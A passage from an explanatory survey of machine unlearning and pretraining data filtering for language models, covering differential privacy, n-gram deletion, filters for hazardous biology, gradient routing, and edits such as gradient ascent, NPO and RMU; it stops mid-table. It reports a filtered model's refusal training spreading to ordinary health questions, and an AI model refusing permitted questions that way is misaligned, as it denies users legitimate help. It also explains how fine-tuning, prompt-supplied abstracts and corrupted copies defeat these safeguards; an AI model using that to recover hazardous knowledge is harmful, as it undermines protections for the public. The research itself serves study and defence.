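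VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence, not a person or a fact. Google's sampling could put the same document into the training mixture up to seven times, and each repeat counts separately, so in the worst case the factor for one short page is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna (2025), who announced the model, write that it essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. Where data maps clearly to users, they recommend protecting everything from one user as a unit. Web pages don't map clearly to people, so the developer would need the complete list of pages about the vet to protect them as a unit. Hazardous knowledge is harder still to cover, because a differentially private model can learn it much as an ordinary model would if thousands of documents teach it.

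### What counts as the same text

Even the 40 listed pages are less definite than they look, because the developer must decide what counts as a copy of them. Software commonly compares n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. Liu and colleagues call a passage a member of a corpus if it shares at least one n-gram with any document there. Their retraining experiment, in which models went on completing passages that the researchers had deleted, shows how much depends on n. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model and passages of 50 tokens, the results were:

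| Matching tokens in a row that trigger deletion | Share of the corpus deleted | Deleted passages that the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (exact copies) | 0.05% | 40% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 8% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 31% | 1.1% |

After exact deletion, the smallest model, with about 300 million parameters, still completed 48%, and the three larger models completed about 40%. So within this range, using a larger model doesn't eliminate the problem.

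Models can still produce some deleted passages, partly because near-duplicates remain in the training data. Deleting exact copies of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution was not enough because other pages quote it with small differences, such as "where in" for "wherein" or a missing comma. Other passages share short stretches with pages built from the same template. For instance, an essay-selling site repeats one sales pitch with a different essay title in the middle, so a model can learn the pitch from the other pages and copy the title from the prompt. Some text is predictable, like the ten times table or an alphabetical list of American states. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had produced a deleted passage that none of these factors could explain.

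No single value of n solves all of these problems. At n = 50, one changed word in the wrong place can make the filter miss a copy. At n = 5, the filter also matches ordinary phrases, so it deletes roughly 600 times as much text as exact matching does, and it still misses the times table. A developer with a corpus of trillions of tokens could not reasonably delete a third of it to remove some memorised boilerplate.

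Anyone can deliberately get a text past the filter at any reasonable n. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts that existing models were very unlikely to have seen, including a newspaper article and a blog post, and made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each. They replaced about half the tokens with random ones in some copies and randomly changed the case of letters in others, which changes the tokens but not the words. After brief fine-tuning on such copies, models could often complete the original text word for word without having seen it intact. Cutting the text into chunks of 25 tokens mostly failed to produce this result. Larger models generally did better, so today's best models would probably do better than those tested, which had at most nine billion parameters.

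Liu and colleagues conclude that better string matching wouldn't fix the definition, because it would still leave out other information that reaches the model through how the data is chosen and processed. Until someone finds a better definition, a developer who says it has deleted a text should at least state the matching rule it used.

### Deleting without the rest of the corpus

Retraining, SISA and the certified methods all use the retain set or something the developer saved from training. Somebody who downloads an open model has neither. Even the original developer may prefer a quick edit that uses only the model and the forget set, and several popular methods for language models work this way or nearly so. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) proved in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that such an edit can't always match retraining.

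The simplest example is a learner that looks at numbers marked positive or negative and returns the smallest positive one as its threshold. If one developer's positive numbers are 5, 6 and 20, and another's are 5, 15 and 20, both models consist of the number 5. If both developers then have to delete the 5, retraining would give 6 in the first case and 15 in the second. A forget-only method receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it can't tell them apart, and its result is wrong for at least one of them.

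Choosing the answer at random doesn't help much. Suppose N datasets lead to the same model, but retraining after the deletion would lead to N different ones. The method must give at least one of those N correct answers a probability of 1/N or less, while retraining on the matching dataset produces that answer with certainty. The definition of certified unlearning then requires

1 ≤ e^ε / N + δ

so ε must be at least about ln N. For one standard classifier, the hard-margin support vector machine, Radić and colleagues show that no finite ε covers all datasets and requests, even when each request deletes a single example. They assume only that the method roughly preserves a model when there is nothing to delete. Without that condition, a method that always returned the same useless model could pass.

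In these examples, training discards information that deletion later needs. The researchers calculate that, to handle deletions of up to m examples, the threshold learner must store on the order of m times as much information about its data as the threshold carries. In a ridge-regression example, the positive and negative labels cancel out and every fitted parameter is zero, so the model contains no information about which of the possible datasets it was trained on. Yet correct deletion would require an amount of information proportional to the number of examples. For privacy, the vet would presumably like a model that memorises as little as possible about people, but such a model may be the hardest to correct without going back to the data.

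The theorem doesn't rule out every forget-only edit. A model that had memorised its whole corpus could in principle supply the missing retain set, and large language models do memorise a lot of their training data. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use this memorised data, and they haven't yet applied their bounds to modern architectures. They suggest that existing methods succeed when the request is easy, the model is stable, a substitute for the retain set is available, or the standard is weaker than matching retraining. A developer who wants to promise to match retraining for any deletion request will probably have to keep the retain set, which includes the documents of everyone who hasn't asked for deletion.

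## Filtering and localising with imperfect labels

Nobody can list every document that teaches hazardous biology, so a developer who wants a model without that knowledge needs a rule that software can apply to the whole corpus. Filtering software labels each document before training and removes those it labels unwanted. As with a handmade list, the guarantee covers only the documents it removes.

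A label error can be a miss, which leaves an unwanted document in the corpus, or a false alarm, which removes a wanted one. A stricter filter reduces misses but increases false alarms. Localising, a newer approach, keeps the unwanted documents in training but steers what the model learns from them into a part that the developer deletes afterwards. Its main advantage is that a miss may do much less harm than it would under filtering.

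### A filter for hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the data that passed it. For safety, they used a proxy for truly dangerous knowledge, relying on a multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio and 24,453 scientific papers on subjects such as virus engineering, all of which other researchers had already collected.

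The first stage is a keyword list. A language model read 15,231 of the papers, extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and then checked each term again. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The list includes "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", but also "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". Any document with at least two of the terms goes to the second stage. In the main corpus, 8.42% of the roughly 410 million web documents met this threshold.

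The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It splits each flagged document into chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk is unwanted. If any chunk scores above about 1%, the filter removes the whole document. The researchers set the threshold this low because they preferred false alarms to misses. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

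Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in a final phase with more scientific papers and exercises. In either phase, the researchers could skip the classifier and delete everything the keyword list flagged. Before measuring the effect, they had to fix WMDP-Bio, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others. Guessing scores 25% on both.

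| Filter for web text | Filter for final phase | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

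The filtered models all did about as well as guessing when they rated each answer separately. They did better on the multiple-choice version, which may reflect leftover knowledge of the filtered material or just general skill at such questions. Their general knowledge barely changed. The filters removed millions of harmless documents, but web text is so repetitive that the models could apparently learn the same things from the documents that remained.

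#### What the filtered models could still do

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the hazardous papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models resisted this better than models with any of the safeguards that the researchers had added after training. Earlier safeguards of that kind typically fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, wore off even when the researchers fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

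The researchers don't think 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They suspect that an attacker would find it harder to get suitable text than to run the steps. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise.

A filtered model can also use hazardous facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers. With the right abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with abstracts in the prompt. A model with a search tool could find such abstracts, though the user could probably find them too.

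Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to tamper with than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering is more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

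Image generators may have the same problem. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes models that produced unsafe images even though a safety filter had flagged nothing in their training collections. The rate was 23.1% when the collection consisted of real pictures. The paper argues that pictures the filter missed don't explain this. If so, this is a case of implied content, and better labels couldn't fix it.

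### Counting the errors

A filter's recall is the share of unwanted documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of caught documents that are unwanted. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier achieves 98% recall but only 44% precision.

Suppose a corpus has 400 million documents, of which 4 million are unwanted. A filter with 98% recall catches 3.92 million of these and misses 80,000. If its precision is 44%, those 3.92 million are 44% of what it removes, so it removes 8.9 million in total, including about 5 million good ones.

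The real loss would probably be much larger. An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* shows that the two rates describe the keyword list alone, without the classifier. They also come from a test set in which 10,809 of 30,330 documents, or 36%, were unwanted. Precision depends heavily on that share. If u is the share of documents that are unwanted, r is recall and f is the share of wanted documents that the filter flags by mistake, then

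precision = ur / (ur + (1 − u)f)

On the test set, f works out at about 69%. The test was hard, because the wanted documents were mostly biology papers and web pages that the keyword list had already flagged. On ordinary web text f must be far lower, since the list flagged only 8.42% of the whole corpus. But with 99 wanted documents for every unwanted one, even a low f produces many false alarms:

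| | Unwanted share | Recall | Wanted documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 36% | 98% | 69% | 44% |
| Web corpus, if 1% is unwanted | 1% | 98% | 7.5% | 12% |

In the example, the keyword list would therefore remove nearly 34 million documents, and about 30 million of them would be good.

The classifier is meant to rescue most of these, but it also lets through more unwanted documents. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with the classifier's threshold at 50%, which removed only 0.94% of the web documents, or 3.76 million in the example. Even if all of those were unwanted, 240,000 unwanted documents would remain, three times as many as with the keyword list alone.

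The 98% recall may not carry over to the web either. Nearly all the labelled examples were scientific papers. The researchers had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles, but a forum post that explains a technique in everyday words could contain none of the listed terms. The filter's misses are then likely to be concentrated in certain kinds of writing, and testing it on more papers would not reveal this.

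It is harder to say how much a model would learn from 80,000 missed documents. The web documents averaged about 1,200 tokens, so the missed ones would contain roughly 100 million tokens, a third of the amount in the fine-tuning attack. Those tokens would be scattered among 500 billion others, and despite whatever the real filter missed, the models scored no better than chance when they rated answers separately. But larger models learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues worry that a filter good enough for one generation of models may fail for the next, and point to evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed to influence a model hardly grows with its size.

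### Filtering words instead of documents

One web page in Rathi and Radford (2026), *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, is about hydroponic farming and mentions *E. coli* in a single sentence. A medical-content filter that works on whole documents must either delete the farming advice or keep the medical remark. Rathi and Radford instead label individual tokens. Their filter either leaves the medical tokens visible but stops the model from learning to predict them, or replaces them with a placeholder.

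They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, treating medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as the related knowledge to keep. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged biology knowledge less than filtering documents did. They measured the effect on medicine by how much computation an ordinary model would need to do equally badly on medical text. For the largest model, this was about a thirtieth of the normal amount with document filtering and less than a seven-thousandth with the placeholder method. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

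Models can learn even from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French although its developers had tried to train it on English documents. Some of those documents quoted a little French. A document filter that caught every such quotation would also delete a lot of English text.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering is very sensitive to label errors, but that a poor classifier can still make a good filter. Lowering the threshold makes the filter remove more of the unwanted tokens but also more wanted ones, and with enough training computation this can still work well. This approach suits a developer who fears misses more than false alarms and has plenty of text to spare. It is less suitable when the adjacent knowledge is rare, because the false alarms then remove text that has no substitute in the corpus.

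A model that lacks dangerous knowledge could in principle be harder to control, because it might not recognise a dangerous question. This happened with document filtering, where a model trained to refuse health questions refused ordinary questions almost as often. Models trained with the placeholder method learned the distinction well, and refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training. Rathi and Radford think these models learn to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to refuse a whole subject but not to tell one forbidden subject from another.

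### Giving unwanted knowledge its own place

If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it like any other. In 2024, Alex Cloud and others proposed gradient routing, a training method that restricts which parameters each example's gradient can change. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM.

A language model is a stack of similar blocks. Each block has attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and hidden units, which process each token separately. SGTM uses them as follows:

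1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every block for unwanted knowledge. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 hidden units.
2. When a document has the label "unwanted", the whole model makes the prediction and the program computes the gradient as usual. The program then sets the gradient to zero for all parameters outside the reserved part, so only the reserved part learns from the document.
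3. When a document is confidently labelled as wanted, the program temporarily sets the reserved parameters to zero. This teaches the rest of the model to manage without them.
4. All other documents train the whole model in the normal way. They include the unwanted documents that nobody has labelled.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero for good.

If g₁ is the gradient for the reserved parameters and g₂ the gradient for the rest, step 2 replaces (g₁, g₂) with (g₁, 0).

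#### Absorption

Although step 4 lets an unlabelled document about virus engineering change any parameter, more of the adjustment goes to the reserved ones. Training on the labelled documents has already stored a good deal about the subject in the reserved parameters, so they contribute much of the prediction when the model trains on the unlabelled document. That leaves less for the other parameters to learn. Researchers call this absorption.

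Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a model with 64 million parameters that they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. After training, they gave the model new stories without masking and measured the size of each gradient relative to the parameters it would change. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than in the rest, and English stories did the opposite, as absorption predicts. But in the unreserved parameters, the gradients were of similar size for both languages, so size can't fully explain why those parameters learned so little Spanish. The researchers suspect that the gradients' direction also matters.

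#### Leakage

To find out how much Spanish escaped, Shilov and colleagues labelled only some of the Spanish stories. In one run they left 20% unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. They then trained ordinary models on the same English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and looked for the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish as the SGTM model had after deletion. It was 965,000 tokens. They define leakage as the ratio of the two:

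leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

For a filter, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns as much from each unlabelled token as it normally would. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. It also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

If a leakage of 0.007 carried over to the biology filter, the model would learn about as much from 80,000 missed documents as it normally does from 540. Leakage would probably be higher for biology, because a paper on making a virus more infectious shares most of its words with one on making a vaccine against it, while Spanish and English stories share few.

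SGTM doesn't compensate for false alarms as it does for missed documents. When a wanted document is wrongly labelled unwanted, only the reserved part of the model learns from it, and the developer then deletes that part. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error in the language experiment. Unless the labels caught all the Spanish, SGTM generally removed more of it than filtering did, and its advantage was clearest when the labels caught between 40% and 80%. But it usually left the model worse at English.

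#### Biology on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues also trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They took the labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier and gave each article a single topic, so an article labelled as medicine could contain a lot of unlabelled biology. They compared SGTM with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

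On biology, the filtered models did about as well as an ordinary model would with 4% or 5% of the training computation, and the SGTM model about as well as one with 1%. The next table gives the penalty on other subjects in the same terms. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38% less computation. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps needed to return each model's biology loss to that of an ordinary model.

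| Method | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for biology | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Filter for biology and related subjects | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| RMU | – | – | 50 |

RMU edits a finished model by scrambling its internal response to unwanted text. The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the filtered models were trained on more general text in the time saved. Shilov and colleagues also report a general penalty of 6% for SGTM.

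So SGTM resisted relearning about as well as strict filtering and kept more of the adjacent knowledge. A developer who cares most about medicine and chemistry might still prefer the simple biology filter, which lost only 7% in those fields and resisted relearning for almost as long. To check whether SGTM relearned slowly just because it was a slightly worse model, the researchers also fine-tuned filtered models from earlier points in training, when their general knowledge was no better than SGTM's. SGTM's loss fell faster at first than that of the model with only biology removed, then followed the same path, which suggests that some of the biology was easy to bring back but most was not.

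The 350 steps contained 92 million tokens of biology, compared with about 137 million in the whole Wikipedia corpus, so relearning the subject was not much quicker than learning it the first time.

### Why relearning results differ so much

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found far less resistance in a filtered model. They removed the documents most related to medicine from a corpus, up to 20% of its tokens, and trained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. After further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, this model matched an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. That is about 16 papers at the average length of those used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack.

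The studies measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues used test questions, which require particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi used the loss on journal articles, although their unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages. A few papers may teach a model how journal articles are written, which would lower the loss without teaching it much medicine. In the Wikipedia experiment, both models already knew the style. A developer who reports that a model resists relearning should say what counted as recovery.

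*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that even complete filtering of a subject doesn't determine how quickly a model will learn it later.

Glarou and Jaggi improved on filtering by using some of the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step in the opposite direction on documents from the most medical 5% of the corpus, which makes the model worse at predicting those documents.

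In the billion-parameter model, this raised the amount of text needed for recovery from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the amount only tripled. The method did some extra damage to performance on biology and very little to performance on general text. A false alarm could do more harm here than with filtering, because the program pushes the model away from the document instead of skipping it. Using only the top 5% should reduce that risk, since the classifier flags those documents with the highest confidence.

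### Larger tests of localising

Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. Their largest model had 254 million parameters, and they measured only loss because models of that size are too weak for tests of dangerous abilities. About 4% of their Wikipedia corpus was unwanted, probably a larger share than in a real training corpus. They also expect SGTM models to use hazardous facts supplied in a prompt, just as filtered models do.

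In July 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test, on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules to each block, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always trains that subject's module, and in the main experiments it also trained the shared part of the model about half the time. This deliberately allows some leakage, because the shared part benefits from the text. The developer can switch off any combination of modules, so trusted virologists could use a version that the public can't.

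GRAM closely matched filtering at every model size, both before and after fine-tuning on the unwanted subjects. Both methods became more effective in larger models. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language from a specialist text, which they can learn just as well from other texts, while larger models learn more of the specialist content. These results are encouraging for both methods, but every document in these tests had a correct label.

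Roland and colleagues tested missing labels only in a model with 400 million parameters, where half of all documents had no label. The filter had to treat the unlabelled documents as wanted. An ordinary model reached the filtered model's loss on the unwanted subjects 85% of the way through its training, so the filter had removed little. It reached GRAM's loss 60% of the way through, and GRAM was only slightly worse on other subjects. They attribute the difference to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly. At 60%, GRAM is still far from ignorant of the unwanted subjects, although part of that figure reflects general language skill that no method should remove.

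The best evidence for localising with bad labels therefore comes from models thousands of times smaller than today's largest. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments on models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, but these concern unwanted behaviour that models pick up in later training, so they don't show whether the method can confine knowledge from a full training corpus.

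Localising would also do little to help the vet, because a developer can't reserve a part of the model for every person who might one day ask for deletion, as it can for a subject like virology that it knows in advance is sensitive. Roland and colleagues mention a related method that isolates many individual facts, but its developers have tried it at only one model size. Even for virology, the developer has to choose the subject before training starts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) points out that neither SGTM nor GRAM can help with a finished model, whose knowledge is already spread across its parameters. It proposes moving the hazardous knowledge into removable sections after the model has learned it.

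## Editing a trained model to forget

Most models in use went through ordinary training, so a developer who wants one to forget something has to edit the finished model. The usual method is approximate unlearning, which is brief fine-tuning that makes the model worse at the unwanted text and is meant to leave its other abilities unchanged. There is no proof that the edited model is close to the retraining baseline, so developers judge it by tests. They use the method because it is fast. In one experiment described below, training a model took 9,689 steps and no edit took more than 100.

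Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared 12 methods of this kind and described them as minimising a sum of two terms:

L(θ) = L_F(θ) + λ × L_R(θ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters. The forget term L_F falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain term L_R rises as it gets worse on the retain set, or on whatever text the developer uses instead. The weight λ applies to the retain term. If λ is zero, nothing in the objective prevents the model from forgetting everything, and if λ is very large, the model hardly changes.

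### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Ordinary training minimises −log p(y | x), where y is the text that should follow x. Gradient ascent flips the sign for the forget set:

L_F = average over F of log p(y | x)

Each step of the edit makes the text listed for removal less likely. The edit starts from the finished parameters and doesn't retrace the steps that training took, although it is meant to run training backwards.

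Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The model computes the true token's probability, p, from a score for each possible token, and each step lowers the true token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. That factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.999 when p is 0.001, so the push is stronger once the model has in effect forgotten the token. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model soon answers everything with gibberish. In a test of forgetting two invented authors, the edit worked best after six steps and then deteriorated sharply. A developer could stop early, but the right moment varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

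Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. It treats each forget example as a worse answer that has no better one to go with it. If p is the current probability of the text and p₀ its probability before the edit, then

L_F = (2/β) × average over F of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive setting. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied, for each example, by

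weight = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

The weight starts at 1 and, with β = 1, drops to 0.18 when p is a tenth of p₀ and to 0.02 when p is a hundredth of p₀, so examples the model has already forgotten have almost no effect on further updates. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

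Of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested, only NPO with a retain term could make a model forget 20 of 200 invented authors and largely keep its other abilities. The retain term also improved the forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it helps the model keep the form of an answer while getting the facts wrong, much as a model that had never seen the author would. NPO is gentler than gradient ascent but may leave more behind. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removed the targeted data more strongly.

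Gradient ascent and NPO depend only on the model's output probabilities. They can change any parameter, and the losses don't determine where the changes happen. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead targets the model's internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick one layer and a random direction u. If h(t) is the list for token t in the model being edited and h₀(t) the list in the original model, then

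L_F = average over forget text of |h(t) − c·u|²

L_R = average over retain text of |h(t) − h₀(t)|²

where c is a number that sets how long the target list is. On hazardous text, the edit pushes every token towards the same meaningless list, which the later layers can't use. On other text, it holds the lists where they were. RMU changes parameters only in the chosen layer and the two before it. Whatever the later layers encode about the subject is still there, which makes RMU look more like suppression than removal.

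In the main tests, RMU reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an openly published model, on hazardous-biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But the model also lost introductory virology and computer security, two subjects that MMLU covers. Biology and computing texts would best protect this adjacent knowledge, and Li and colleagues had collected some to use as retain text. But they found that RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text, because similar text could teach the model the unwanted material again. They therefore used a general collection from Wikipedia.

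Multiple-choice scores can hide other damage. Fan and colleagues show that a model edited with NPO or RMU may pick the wrong option on a hazardous question, which counts as success, yet write nonsense when asked to answer in its own words. NPO and RMU scored similarly on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but NPO did much worse on tasks that require writing, such as following instructions or solving school maths problems. Some other methods openly suppress knowledge by training the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set.

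### Benchmarks with tidy forget sets

Researchers mostly test these edits on a few public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | How the benchmark scores success |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Similarity to a retrained model on questions about those authors, and good answers about other invented authors, real authors and general facts |
| MUSE | Harry Potter books or news articles | The model's written answers, and a check on whether it reveals which texts it was trained on |
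| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry | Multiple-choice accuracy close to guessing, with little change in general knowledge and conversation |

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses fictional authors invented by GPT-4, which also wrote 20 questions and answers about each. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget some of them. Retraining only requires repeating the fine-tuning without those pairs, so the edited model can be compared with one that was actually retrained. For each question, TOFU computes a truth ratio, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one. A statistical test then compares the two models' ratios. Zhang and colleagues count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This standard is lenient because such a p-value means only that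 the test found no clear difference. When only two authors are to be forgotten, the test has just 40 questions and could easily miss a difference.

The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions. It includes no retrained model for comparison, since the hazardous knowledge comes from the original training. Li and colleagues use the chemistry questions only for measurement because they were unsure whether making a model forget that material would be worth the loss in general abilities.

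Maini and colleagues wanted a "clean" setup with complete control over the source of each fact, so every document about a TOFU author is on the list. This may resemble the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, as they argue, but not that of the vet with 50 pages, 10 of them unlisted. MUSE also supplies the text to be forgotten. WMDP is closer to practice because it targets knowledge already in the model, as *PreUnlearn* (2026) notes of such benchmarks. But most of the questions that test what the model has kept are far from the hazardous subjects, so an edit can badly damage knowledge close to those subjects and still lose few points.

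*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives a question that fits neither the forget set nor the retain set: "Is Botox (botulinum toxin) an appropriate treatment for migraines?" The toxin is a medicine and a potential weapon, so it is unclear what a model that has forgotten bioweapons should answer. To create overlap at scale, *BLUR* joins questions from the two sets. For example, it follows a question about what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised with one about a kingdom in a different fantasy series. It also replaces wrong options in ordinary multiple-choice questions with terms from the forget text, so an algebra question might offer "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme, as a possible answer.

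Existing methods did significantly worse on these questions than on the original benchmarks, and plain gradient ascent often matched or beat newer methods. This suggests that the mere presence of forbidden terms triggers the edits. But most of BLUR's generated questions overlap with the unwanted knowledge only in wording, as when an algebra question contains a virology word. The Botox question is harder because it overlaps in substance.

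*RA²* (2026) uses a measure called forget-adjacent utility, which tests whether a model can still answer a harmless question when the prompt mentions a nearby name, citation or topic from the removed subject. Methods with similar general scores differed sharply on this measure. *PreUnlearn* tries to predict the damage before the edit, using forget and retain sets drawn from groups of Wikipedia passages with similar meanings.

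### Why the damage spreads

Let g_f be the gradient of the prediction loss on a forget example and g_r the gradient on a retained one. If an edit takes a small step of size η that raises the first loss, then

change in the retained loss ≈ η × (g_f · g_r)

Both losses rise when the two gradients point in similar directions, but if the gradients are perpendicular, the retained example's loss does not change at first.

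A model with two parameters shows where the alignment comes from. Suppose it scores each question by w · x, where w = (w₁, w₂) holds the parameters and x describes the question by two features: how much it draws on virology, and how much on general medicine. The probability of a right answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). The gradient of the loss is then −(1 − p)x, so

g_f · g_r = (1 − p_f)(1 − p_r)(x_f · x_r)

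The first two factors are positive, so the gradients align whenever the questions' features overlap.

Let the model start with w = (2, 2). The developer wants it to forget how to make a virus more infectious and to keep its knowledge of vaccines and broken bones. The forget question has no second feature, so gradient ascent changes only w₁. Suppose the developer stops when w₁ reaches −2:

| Question | Features | Chance of a right answer before, w = (2, 2) | After gradient ascent, w = (−2, 2) | After repair, w = (−2, 7.33) |
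|---|---|---|---|---|
| More infectious virus (forget) | (1, 0) | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Vaccine (adjacent) | (0.8, 0.6) | 94% | 40% | 94% |
| Broken bone (remote) | (0, 1) | 88% | 88% | 99.9% |

The model's accuracy on the vaccine question falls by more than half, although that question was not a target for unlearning. If the retain set contains only the broken-bone question, the retain term does not measure this damage. A developer who uses general Wikipedia text to protect a biology model is in roughly the same position.

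If the vaccine question is in the retain set, the retain term can restore its answer by raising w₂ to 7.33, so that the model relies on the feature that the forget question lacks. This gets harder as the two questions' features overlap more. For a question with features (0.99, 0.14), w₂ would have to reach about 30. If the features were identical, no parameters could separate the two questions.

Real models learn many more features, but the same pattern appears. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how far retained examples were from the forget set in a model's internal representations, and found that an edit did the most damage to the closest ones. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU on similar grounds, because its random push does not depend on which features wanted and unwanted knowledge share.

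### Editing models with less entanglement

Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, have long suspected that entanglement causes this collateral damage. Earlier studies had varied the data or the unlearning method but kept the model the same. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) varied only the model.

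They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to forget. To control entanglement, they used SGTM, which steers labelled text into reserved parameters during training. One model was trained without SGTM, and the other five used it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They didn't delete the reserved parameters afterwards because they wanted models that retained biology knowledge but stored it more separately.

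To check that this had worked, they recorded the final-layer activity for samples of biology articles and other articles, and measured how far apart the two groups were. By all three measures, separation increased with more SGTM, most of all between 40% and 60%.

They then applied three unlearning methods to each model. The first was RMU. The second, weighted gradient ascent, concentrates on tokens that the model predicts confidently and adds ordinary training on the retain set. The third, weight divergence regularisation, trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters away from their starting values. Its loss doesn't use the forget set, so the model forgets whatever training on the retain set doesn't preserve.

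The researchers compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that the typical probability of the right token had fallen by about a third. The cost is the rise in loss on retained articles:

| Method | Cost in the most entangled model, relative to the most disentangled ones |
|---|---|
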